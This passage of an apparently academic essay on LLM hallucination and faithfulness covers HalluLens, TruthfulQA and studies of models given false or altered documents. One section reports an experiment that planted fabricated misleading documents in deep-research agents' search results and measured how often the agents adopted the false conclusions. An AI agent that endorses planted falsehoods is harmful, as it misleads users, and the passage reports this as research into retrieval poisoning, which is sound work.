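The number of falsehoods that the definition doesn't count as hallucinations depends on the subject. When Ravichander and colleagues asked models to find US senators who had attended particular colleges, the models often got the senators' education wrong even though the correct information was commonly in the text the researchers searched (Type A). When the researchers asked about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared together in any document,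 so the invented meetings were seldom Type B.

The results for computer code were different. Ravichander and colleagues collected the names of packages (bundles of reusable code) that models imported in Python programs but that the official Python index didn't list. OLMo, an open model with published training data, produced 73 such names, and 28 of them (38%) were in its data. Meta hadn't disclosed the training data for Llama 3 70B, so they searched C4, a public collection of web text, instead and found 21 of that model's 29 names (72%).

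In some of the matching documents, these "incorrect facts" seem less like claims. Some of the names belonged to files within someone's own project, some to discontinued packages, and some to programs in other languages. One of OLMo's names was "your_project_directory", a placeholder that no author meant as a package. Another name on the list, "rest_framework", is the name programmers use to import a library that the index lists as "djangorestframework", so code containing it can work. Finding a string in the training data doesn't show that the data supports the claim a model makes with it. The same goes for misconceptions, since a page that debunks a myth also has to state it.

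### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, published by Lin and colleagues in 2022, was the best-known test of popular misconceptions. It showed that language models can learn human falsehoods from their training text. Surveys often list it as a hallucination benchmark, but Bang and colleagues argue that it measures factuality, because a model that repeats a common myth is reproducing its data accurately. This follows from their definition of hallucination, but it would seem odd to a user who asks about sleepwalkers and gets a false answer based on folklore.

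Their other criticisms don't depend on the definition. The questions have leaked into training data, so high scores no longer mean much. The usual scoring method, MC1, doesn't ask the model to write anything either. It offers several answers to a question $q$ and picks the answer $a$, made up of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, with the highest value of

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

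MC1 measures how probable the exact wording of each option is. A false option can score highest because its tone is closer to the model's usual style, and longer options tend to score lower because each extra token either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Bang and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 405B with MC1 and found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, where the model was marked wrong but could have been right.

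Some of the official answers are also doubtful. When asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", Llama answered that people often attribute it to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. The official answer is that nobody knows, and the benchmark scored Llama as wrong. Another official answer is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. That answer was outdated for a time after the benchmark came out, because Thailand had decriminalized cannabis.

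### When any document will do

Bang and colleagues recognize that training data contains contradictions. Their rule is that content isn't a hallucination if it is "supported by any part of the training data", and they apply this to controversial statements too. It resembles the compromise of working out what each encyclopedia supports separately and then pooling the results. If $D$ is the set of training documents, the claims that pass are

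$$\text{Supp}(D) = \{c : d \models c \text{ for some } d \in D\},$$

where $d \models c$ means that document $d$ supports claim $c$. With both kinds of web page in $D$, a model can place Obama's birth in Hawaii or in Kenya without hallucinating. A body of text that covers much of the public web will contain almost any falsehood that people commonly believe, so almost any common falsehood passes.

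The rule also gives a perverse result when the data grows. If $D \subseteq D'$, then $\text{Supp}(D) \subseteq \text{Supp}(D')$, so adding documents can stop a claim from counting as a hallucination but can never make a claim count as one. Suppose a developer adds a page describing the imaginary Storyhouse and retrains the model, which gives the same answer as before. Under the rule, the answer is no longer a hallucination, although the shop still doesn't exist.

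Stricter rules have their own problems. If a claim passes only when no document contradicts it, "Obama was born in Hawaii" counts as a hallucination because conspiracy sites deny it. If a claim passes when most documents on the subject support it, the Obama claim passes, but so does every misconception that is repeated more often than it is corrected. Giving reliable documents more weight would help with both problems, but the evaluator would need to know what is true to judge which documents are reliable. Removing the false documents would let fewer false claims pass, but it wouldn't eliminate the model's errors, since Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make them even after training on error-free data.

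### Testing against data nobody can see

Bang and colleagues think their definition has an advantage because it judges a model's answers against its training data, whereas outside standards of truth can be controversial. But most developers keep their training data secret, so outside evaluators usually can't check answers against it. The three new tests in *HalluLens* use substitutes for the training data.

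The test of short answers assumes that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. Software selects 5,000 pages across ten levels of difficulty based on each page's prominence, a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. A language model writes a question and then a brief answer from one section of each page. Each evaluation uses new questions, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. Another model judges whether the tested model refused to answer and, if not, whether its response agrees with the answer key. One sample question is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. President Truman relieved him of command, and General Ridgway relieved him by taking over, so if the key has only one of these names, the other could be marked as a hallucination.

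The test of long answers has 250 prompts, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. One model splits each response into claims and checks them against the most relevant passages from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues left out web search because it would bring in facts newer than the training data. The verdicts agreed with human judgments in 76.8% of cases.

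When a question is about something that doesn't exist, a model fails if it responds as though the thing exists. Software combined parts of real names to make 8,000 names for nonexistent species and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked that they weren't in databases of real ones. Language models invented another 1,950 businesses, events and products, which Bang and colleagues checked with a search engine.

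The table shows results for five of the 13 models, all of them from 2024. The first three columns are for short answers.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | Claims supported in long answers | Nonexistent things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
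| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

No model was best at everything. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but treated two-thirds of the false species and medicines as real. Llama 3.1 405B rarely treated anything nonexistent as real and made the fewest errors when it answered, but it declined to answer more than half of the short questions, all of which had answers on Wikipedia.

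These tests don't measure quite what the definition describes. If a model repeats a mistake from a website in its training data, the answer isn't a hallucination under the definition, but the short-answer test marks it as one because it contradicts Wikipedia. In the long-answer test, a claim from a newspaper in the training data counts as unsupported if it isn't on the Wikipedia pages. Testing with things that don't exist is also imperfect, because they can still appear in the training data, as the nonexistent packages in C4 do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), which reuses all three tests, describes Wikipedia as a proxy and points out that the third test measures failure to abstain and doesn't directly identify fabricated statements.

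In practice, the short-answer test is close to a test of factuality against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues compared it with SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, and found that the two ranked models similarly. These scores hardly reflect the sharp distinction that the definition draws between hallucination and factuality. Bang and colleagues suggest that SimpleQA could also serve as a hallucination test if evaluators interpreted its scores differently.

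Later results cover mostly open models. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several passes. Dream-7B, which was initialized with the parameters of the ordinary language model Qwen2.5-7B, was wrong in 92.5% of the short answers it attempted, compared with 89.1% for Qwen. So a model can inherit most of what another model learned and still reproduce it less accurately.

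*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports on a family of Swiss models whose training data is entirely public. The smaller model abstained on invented businesses, events and products 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0% for the previous version. On short questions about real things, its rate of wrong answers barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.5% of all questions, while the larger model's rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. (These rates include refused questions in the total and come from a different judge, so they aren't comparable with the table.) Because the data is public, the Apertus team could in principle have tested the definition directly by searching the training text for each wrong answer, but they used the Wikipedia substitute like everyone else.

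### Different errors, different remedies

Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factuality mainly because they think the two need different remedies. A model that abstains when it is unsure hallucinates less, but it doesn't give more correct answers. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the short questions and got only 9% right. To improve factuality, developers have to supply information, for example by retrieving documents, and someone may still have to check the result.

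The Tokyo answer fits this argument well. Everything the model read may have agreed on Tokyo, so it has little reason to be unsure. Training it to abstain when unsure wouldn't help much, but giving it a current web page would. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of questions about law, research, medicine and programming, web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Opus's rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming. The averages count outdated facts and inventions together, so they don't show that search is especially good at correcting outdated facts.

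The definition doesn't group errors by the remedy they need. Retrieval also helps when the training data never covered a topic, and Bang and colleagues class a made-up answer on such a topic as a hallucination. The errors about senators are hallucinations too, but the right facts were often already in the training data, so the model mainly needed to recall them better.

Kim and colleagues sort errors into groups that correspond more closely to the remedies, and their method doesn't require access to the training data. They ask the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording gets the correct answer, the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and changing the prompt or settings may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs outside information or retraining. When they re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, the methods for reducing errors worked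 far better on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one wording. This test would normally group an outdated fact with a fact the model never learned, because both call for new information, whereas Bang and colleagues separate them into factuality problems and hallucinations.

Copied errors and misconceptions are harder to fix with retrieval than outdated facts are. A recent page will usually give the current Olympic host, but a search about a popular myth may well return another page that repeats it. A false answer based on that page still meets both parts of the definition, because it agrees with both the training data and the input.

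## Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

When a model repeats a myth from a web page, its answer may be faithful to the page even though the myth is false. Whether the answer is also false depends on whether it states the myth as fact or only reports what the page says.

### "According to the document"

Suppose the bridge opened in 1933 but an encyclopedia entry gives 1932, and a user pastes in the entry and asks for a summary. The sentence "According to the entry, the bridge opened in 1932" would be true, but "The bridge opened in 1932" would be false.

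The philosopher David Lewis, in *Truth in fiction* (1978), analyzed a similar phrase. "Holmes lives in Baker Street" isn't true of any real person, but it becomes true with "in the Sherlock Holmes stories" in front. People often leave those words out because listeners supply them. Lewis treats the phrase as an intensional operator, which means that the truth of the whole sentence depends on more than whether the part after the phrase is actually true. To evaluate it, take the worlds where someone tells the story $f$ as known fact, and keep those that differ least from ours. If $N_f$ is the set of these nearest worlds, then

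$$\text{"in } f, A\text{" is true if and only if } N_f \subseteq A.$$

Lewis also offers a version that measures the difference from the worlds that the story's original community believed in.

The nearest worlds match ours wherever the story allows. So it is true in the Holmes stories that Paris is the capital of France, whether or not Arthur Conan Doyle mentions it. Inspector Lestrade's blood type varies among the nearest worlds, so the stories don't determine it.

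People usually read "according to" more strictly when it refers to a document. Few would accept "according to the entry, Paris is the capital of France" if the entry were only about a bridge. Let $S_d$ be the set of all worlds where everything in document $d$ holds, not just the nearest ones. On the strict reading, "according to $d$, $p$" is true if $S_d \subseteq p$, whereas $p$ by itself is true if $w^* \in p$.

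| Output | Does the entry support the date? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Yes | No |
| According to the entry, the bridge opened in 1932. | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1933. | No | Yes |
| According to the entry, the bridge opened in 1933. | No | No |

An attributed claim is true exactly when the document supports it, so it is true whenever it is faithful. Without the attribution, a faithful claim can still be false.

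Most summaries leave out the attribution, which usually does no harm because someone who asks for a summary of an essay takes each sentence as a report of what the essay says. But suppose a company builds a search assistant with hidden instructions to answer only from retrieved documents. A user asks "When did the bridge open?" and the assistant answers "1932", the date given in the documents, which is wrong. Given the instructions, the answer means "according to the retrieved documents, 1932", which is true. The user never saw the instructions, so they take the answer as a plain statement about the bridge, which is false. A visible link to the source helps only if the user treats it as an attribution and not as proof.

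In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis warns that applying his analysis directly to an inconsistent story makes everything true in it. A document that contradicts itself causes the same problem as the two disagreeing encyclopedias, and we can solve it the same way, by attributing each claim to a particular passage.

### Models given false documents

Search results often mix accurate information with outdated or misleading claims, as *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) points out. Several groups have tested how models handle the misleading claims.

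*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on passages that contradict well-known facts. For about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a grade-school science test, a language model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option. One question asks which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes wood as magnetic and mentions shipbuilders who used magnetized wood. The instructions tell the model to use only the information in the passage, so the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic".

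GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage, but when given the fabricated passages, it gave the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues consider this a serious failure of faithfulness, since people who read a sample of the passages found the expected answer 95% of the time.

A higher score on this test means more false sentences. This scoring makes sense if the answers are reports about the passage, as the instructions imply. But the question is about real branches, so a model that answers "Wood is buoyant" is correct, even though it has disobeyed the instructions.

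Another FaithEval task avoids this problem. It has 1,500 items in which documents disagree, for example about whether the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker or William Shakespeare. The expected answer is "conflict", which truthfully describes the documents without committing the model to either name. OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged 6%. *Thomson* (2026), which relates its tests to legal practice, uses this task and one with missing information, but not the one with fabricated science.

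Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, ran a more alarming version in medicine. They started with 203 questions comparing a treatment with an alternative, each with reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Removing three failed replacements left 809 altered questions.

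Nine models answered, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they could choose "uncertain". Without trial reports, they chose it more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers for both. A prompt encouraging skepticism helped only a little. Even with that prompt, altering the treatment raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. Some models flagged an oddity but explained it away. One suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

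The questions in this experiment begin with "Given these studies", which is close to an explicit "according to", so the answer "Higher" can be a true report of what the altered studies found about heroin. But a patient who reads the answer as medical advice could be harmed, and Mo and colleagues found that most answers came with no warning. They conclude that the models they tested don't distinguish between faithfulness and safety, though they don't argue that models should always resist such evidence.

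Both experiments give the model one body of evidence. Deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports, can compare evidence from different sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects them from false evidence. For each of 100 research tasks, a model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading. They then added these documents to the agents' search results.

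Zhu and colleagues counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned, quoted or refuted it. The scoring rule therefore distinguishes asserting $p$ from asserting "according to the document, $p$".

The agents never adopted the false conclusion in their reports without the planted documents. When one was planted, they adopted it in an average of 54.7% of reports, across two agent frameworks and three models. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. Style mattered more, as documents that looked like papers worked 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Timing mattered most, as a document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report worked 85.5% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested separately, adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports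 with one document and 54% with three.

The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had classified every document as misleading. They could identify the falsehood when asked to check a document, but often endorsed it when using the same document for research. Each false conclusion had a supporting source, so an evaluator who checked only for support could have passed these reports.

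### True additions in early summaries

The opposite case, a true claim that the source doesn't support, came up early in research on summarization. In their 2020 study of BBC articles, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators use Wikipedia and Google Search to judge 1,869 summaries that contained unsupported material. Of the summaries from the best system, which was built from the pretrained model BERT, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The three other systems produced unfaithful but true summaries between 2.6% and 5.4% of the time. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, so the figures for unfaithful but true summaries may be slightly low.

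Journalists added unsupported material too, in 76.9% of their summaries. The dataset used each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and a good introduction often contains something the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Systems trained on these sentences therefore had many unsupported additions to imitate. Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers disagreed about whether to tolerate true additions, and argued for accepting them when they make a summary better. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, and a journalist could reasonably write "President Obama".

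A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung made a stronger case for such additions in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article doesn't support the added title and first name, but they are true and help the reader.

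They labeled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries by the model BART. The source articles supported 1,921 of them. Of the rest, 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and not true, and 55 misrepresented something in the article. Entities that the annotators could neither confirm nor refute online counted as not true. About half of the unsupported entities were true, a much larger share than in the 2020 study. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2020 study judged whole summaries, and one false detail makes a whole summary false.

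Cao, Dong and Cheung compared two probabilities for each entity $e$ to sort true additions from false ones automatically. The first, $P(e \mid c)$, is conditioned only on the rest of the summary, $c$, and the second, $P(e \mid c, S)$, is also conditioned on the article, $S$. They expected the article to make little difference to the probability of a false entity. A classifier that used both probabilities, along with whether the entity appeared in the article, separated true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking only whether the entity appeared in the article.

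Neither study measured true corrections. Maynez and colleagues told annotators that a summary contradicting its article was not factual, so a summary that fixed a reporter's mistake would have counted as false. Cao, Dong and Cheung left the 55 misrepresentations out of their experiments. These choices were reasonable when most contradictions were errors, but models now have enough background knowledge to correct their sources.

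### When models correct their sources

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these corrections in *Harmful Factuality*. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a student's work that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of ancient China's Spring and Autumn period. The paper calls this a "harmful factuality hallucination" because the summary is true but contradicts what the student wrote.

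They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other entities in two ways. In "hard" replacement, GPT-4o chose a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In "soft" replacement, they added random noise to the vector $v$ that the model BERT assigns to the entity,

$$\hat v = v + \alpha\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

and substituted the vocabulary word whose vector was most similar to $\hat v$. With a small $\alpha$, this might turn Einstein into the physicist Niels Bohr.

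Eight models then summarized the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. For the summaries and rephrasings, a program checked which version of each entity appeared in the output.

| Altered version appears? | Original appears? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Faithfulness adherence |
| No | Yes | Harmful factuality |
| Yes | Yes | Dual presence |
| No | No | Entity omission |

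Most summaries are much shorter than the text, so omission was the most common result, at 68–85%. The published rates of harmful factuality look low because they are shares of *all* altered entities, including the omitted ones. The table also gives the share among entities that the summary mentioned in either version, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Soft, all entities | Soft, mentioned entities | Hard, all entities | Hard, mentioned entities |
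|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more, probably because they have more world knowledge. Comparisons within a model family mostly fit this. GPT-4o restored nearly twice as many soft replacements as GPT-4o mini, and Llama 8B restored more than twice as many as Llama 1B. But size isn't the whole explanation, since o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had the highest rate.

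The gap between soft and hard replacement may partly reflect how the soft method works. It replaces even a name of several words with a single vocabulary word, so some of the results probably looked like typing errors. Restoring the original in those cases would be closer to proofreading than to contradicting the author.

Rephrasing produced similar results, with more variation. Although the models were instructed to preserve the meaning, GPT-4o restored 10.5% of soft replacements and 2.3% of hard ones. The reasoning model o1 restored fewer than 1% of either.

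The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered text. They then gave the model the altered text and offered the original and altered versions as options. GPT-4.1 chose the altered version 64% of the time after hard replacement and 40% after soft replacement. Llama 1B, the smallest model, chose it 79% and 70% of the time. The larger model was again less faithful, and this was easier to see in a forced choice than in a summary, which could omit the entity.

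Entities near the start of a text seemed especially prone to correction. When summarizing, GPT-4o restored 11.8% of soft replacements from the first quarter of the text but only 1.0% from the last quarter. Much of this difference arises because summaries mention early entities more often. Among entities that were mentioned, the rates were 41% for the first quarter and 21% for the last.

For hard replacements in the first quarter of the text, GPT-4o's correction rate fell from 4.4% to 1.7% when the researchers excluded entities that appeared more than once. They note that the overall pattern stayed the same, but the drop suggests that corrections depend partly on repetition, perhaps because frequently repeated names are also better known, or because repeated mentions give the model more clues about who is meant.

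### Three mechanisms and a prompt

To find out why models restore the originals, Li and colleagues examined outputs that contained both versions of an entity. They identified three mechanisms:

- **Error correction.** The model recognizes a mistake and contrasts the two versions. A text that makes Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain becomes "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain in the world".
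- **Coreference and homonym mixing.** The model loses track of which names refer to the same thing. It might treat IBM and International Business Machines as two companies, or confuse George Washington with the city.
- **Conflation and fabrication.** The model merges separate things into an invented event. A text mentions a film starring Leonardo DiCaprio and an award for Brad Pitt, and the output has both men starring in an award-winning film.

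GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each mechanism appeared in a sample of outputs, from 0 to 5. In summaries of texts with soft replacements, GPT-4.1's own outputs scored 2.1 for error correction, about twice their scores for the other two mechanisms. GPT-4o mini's outputs scored higher for conflation (1.35) than for error correction (0.97). These ratings are only indirect evidence about silent corrections, which by definition contain just the original. But they suggest that some apparent corrections come from confusion, which is as likely to produce a falsehood as a truth.

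A short prompt telling models to use only the context and knowledge in the text, and not their "interior knowledge", reduced the behavior considerably. In summaries of texts with soft replacements, the rate fell by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1's dropping from over 5% to below 2.5%. The prompt makes a model's output more faithful to its source, but if a product presents that output without attribution, the prompt also makes the model more likely to pass on the source's mistakes.

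### Whether a silent correction is a fault

Li and colleagues call such corrections "harmful factuality". They argue that people in law, medicine and scientific research often need to preserve the errors in an original document to analyze them. If a witness testified that a traffic light was green and a camera shows that it was red, a transcript that changes the testimony to "red" removes evidence about the witness. A teacher who reads a corrected summary of the essay on Confucius won't find out that the student needs help.

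The "according to" operator strengthens this argument. Readers normally take a summary as a report, so they read "Confucius was a Chinese philosopher" as "according to the essay, Confucius was a Chinese philosopher", which is false. The silent correction is true only as a statement about Confucius, but the user asked for a summary of the essay.

A model's corrections can also be wrong. If an article names a prime minister who took office last week, a model trained earlier might replace the name with the predecessor's in its summary. The summary would then be both unfaithful and false, and readers couldn't tell from the summary alone.

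The case for correction is strongest when the user wants to know about the world. A patient who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the right dose, even if the leaflet in the prompt has a misprint. Mo and colleagues suggest that models should perhaps question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, go further and treat staying accurate under the pressures of a task as a form of reliability. A model fails their test if it leaves a user's false claim uncorrected, whereas it fails FaithEval's counterfactual task if it contradicts a false passage.

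True additions seem more acceptable than corrections, and Lewis's more generous operator helps explain why. The article about Juncker never mentions that he is Commission President, but it is compatible with his being so. He holds that office in the nearest worlds where everything in the article is true, so on Lewis's analysis it is true in the article that he is Commission President. The student's essay contradicts the fact that Confucius was Chinese, so he isn't Chinese in any world where everything in the essay is true. A reader can therefore consistently accept additions and object to silent corrections. Additions can still be out of place. The Klarna chatbot gave correct programming help that Klarna hadn't asked it to provide, and a court transcript shouldn't contain any additions.

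Whether an output should follow its source or correct it depends on the output's purpose, but failing to mention the source's error is a problem either way. A patient who is given the correct dose, but not told that the leaflet is wrong, may follow the leaflet next time.

### Reporting the source and flagging the error

An obvious way to be both faithful and true is to report the source's claim and then correct it, as in "The essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but he was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period." Editors do something similar when they reproduce a mistake and mark it "sic". In a transcript, the correction can go in a separate note so that the record stays intact.

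Existing measures treat this answer differently. It fails a strict test of faithfulness because the second half contradicts the essay. In Li and colleagues' scheme, it is a case of dual presence, which occurred for at most 1.6% of altered entities in the main summarization tests. It passes under Zhu and colleagues' rule, since refuting a false conclusion doesn't count as adopting it. A fairer test would check each claim against what it describes, comparing the attributed claim with the essay and the other claim with the facts.

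A model also has to notice the error, which is harder when the source is persuasive. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognized nearly all of a set of false claims when they were presented alone, but far fewer when they came with fabricated evidence that had been refined over several rounds. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models were much worse at telling true news from false claims when the false claims were newly generated than when they came from fact-checkers' archives. The two sets of false claims also differed in format and source, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

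A model can notice that a claim is false and still not correct it, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested eight models on 300 false claims. They presented each claim by itself and then inside routine work requests, which specified a task and an output format and discouraged unsolicited comments. The table lists some of the models and the share of claims each corrected.

| Model | Claim by itself | Claim inside a task |
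|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

These figures probably overstate how often a single request goes uncorrected. Each claim had up to ten task versions, and the researchers seem to have counted a claim as uncorrected if the model complied with any of them. Models that didn't correct a claim were also partly following instructions. Even so, models that reliably corrected a claim in isolation often failed to correct it during ordinary work, where a correction would be useful.

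An internal analysis of one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, found that it assigned the false words about the same probability in both settings, but its early layers attended less to them when they were part of a task. Adding a "correction" direction to the model's internal activity raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, apparently on claims it had previously left uncorrected. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how the model chooses its response rather than from missing knowledge.

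Instructions to check sources help less reliably. Zhu and colleagues told one of their agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found independent support, and to qualify or omit weak claims. Adoption of the false conclusions fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report instead lowered the rate to 20–58%. With both measures, it ranged from 15% to 62%, and one model did worse than with either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

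Encouraging models to flag problems can also make them less accurate on sources that have none. When Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages dropped from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

A model can be wrong when it flags an error in its source. Suppose the article about the new prime minister is right, and the model reports the name correctly but adds that the predecessor is still in office. The reader sees both claims and can check which is true. If the model had silently replaced the new prime minister's name with the predecessor's, the reader would see only the wrong name.

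## Confident errors, hedged errors and refusals

A model can answer a question flatly, hedge its answer or decline to answer. If a bridge opened in 1933 and a user asks for the year, the answer "1932" is false, while "I don't know" makes no claim about the bridge. Researchers disagree about whether "I'm not sure, but possibly 1932" is a hallucination. Some count every wrong answer as one, and others count only the wrong answers that a model gives without signaling doubt.

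Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend the narrower definition, writing that an error with appropriate hedging "is not a hallucination; it is a hypothesis offered for consideration". They give the example of a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from guesses rather than for knowing everything. Kim and colleagues add that plausibility is no longer a useful criterion, because current models are so fluent that nearly everything they output sounds plausible. A confident error is also more dangerous, because it gives the reader no reason to check. They treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses doubt, so a bare "1932" counts as confident even if the model gave it a low probability.

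Usage varies even within one research group. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues first describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", but later imagine a model that hallucinates on every question while stating 0% confidence in each answer. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as any false information a model outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

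### Knowing how often and knowing which

Yona and colleagues explain why a model doesn't just keep quiet when it is wrong by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. A model discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the errors.

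The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers, leaving about 36 of the original 75 per 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28% of its right answers, and this loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

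Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate all their truths from their errors. As evidence, they point out that methods for detecting truth from a model's internal activity generalize poorly to new topics, and that models sometimes have high internal confidence in false answers. The simulation shows what is lost when models separate truths from errors poorly, but it can't show that they won't get better at it. Yona and colleagues consider whether better methods will find a reliable internal marker of truth, but doubt that one marker could cover every obscure fact.

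### Matching words to internal doubt

They propose "faithful uncertainty", which means that the doubt a model expresses should match its intrinsic uncertainty. A model is intrinsically uncertain to the extent that it would give conflicting answers if asked the same question again. It should hedge if it answers "1932" six times out of ten and names other years the rest of the time, but it can state the year without hedging if it answers "1932" every time.

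"Faithful" here means faithful to the model's own behavior, not to a source document, so an evaluator can check faithful uncertainty without knowing when the bridge opened. For the same reason, faithful uncertainty doesn't guarantee truth. A model that learned the wrong year from an encyclopedia might repeat it every time with full confidence, and would be both faithful and wrong. Yona and colleagues call such answers "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations, and think only more knowledge will fix them.

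Current models usually sound confident whatever their internal state. Training them to hedge is difficult because a fixed set of examples goes out of date as the model learns. If the model can already answer a question correctly, an example with the answer "I don't know" trains it to express false doubt. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by sampling several answers from the model itself and grouping those that mean the same thing. The model is then rewarded for expressing confidence in answers from large groups and doubt about answers from small ones.

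Yona and colleagues also respond to the worry that users prefer decisive answers. They suggest that a hedge can apply to just part of an answer, such as a single date or line of code.

### Semantic illusions and confabulations

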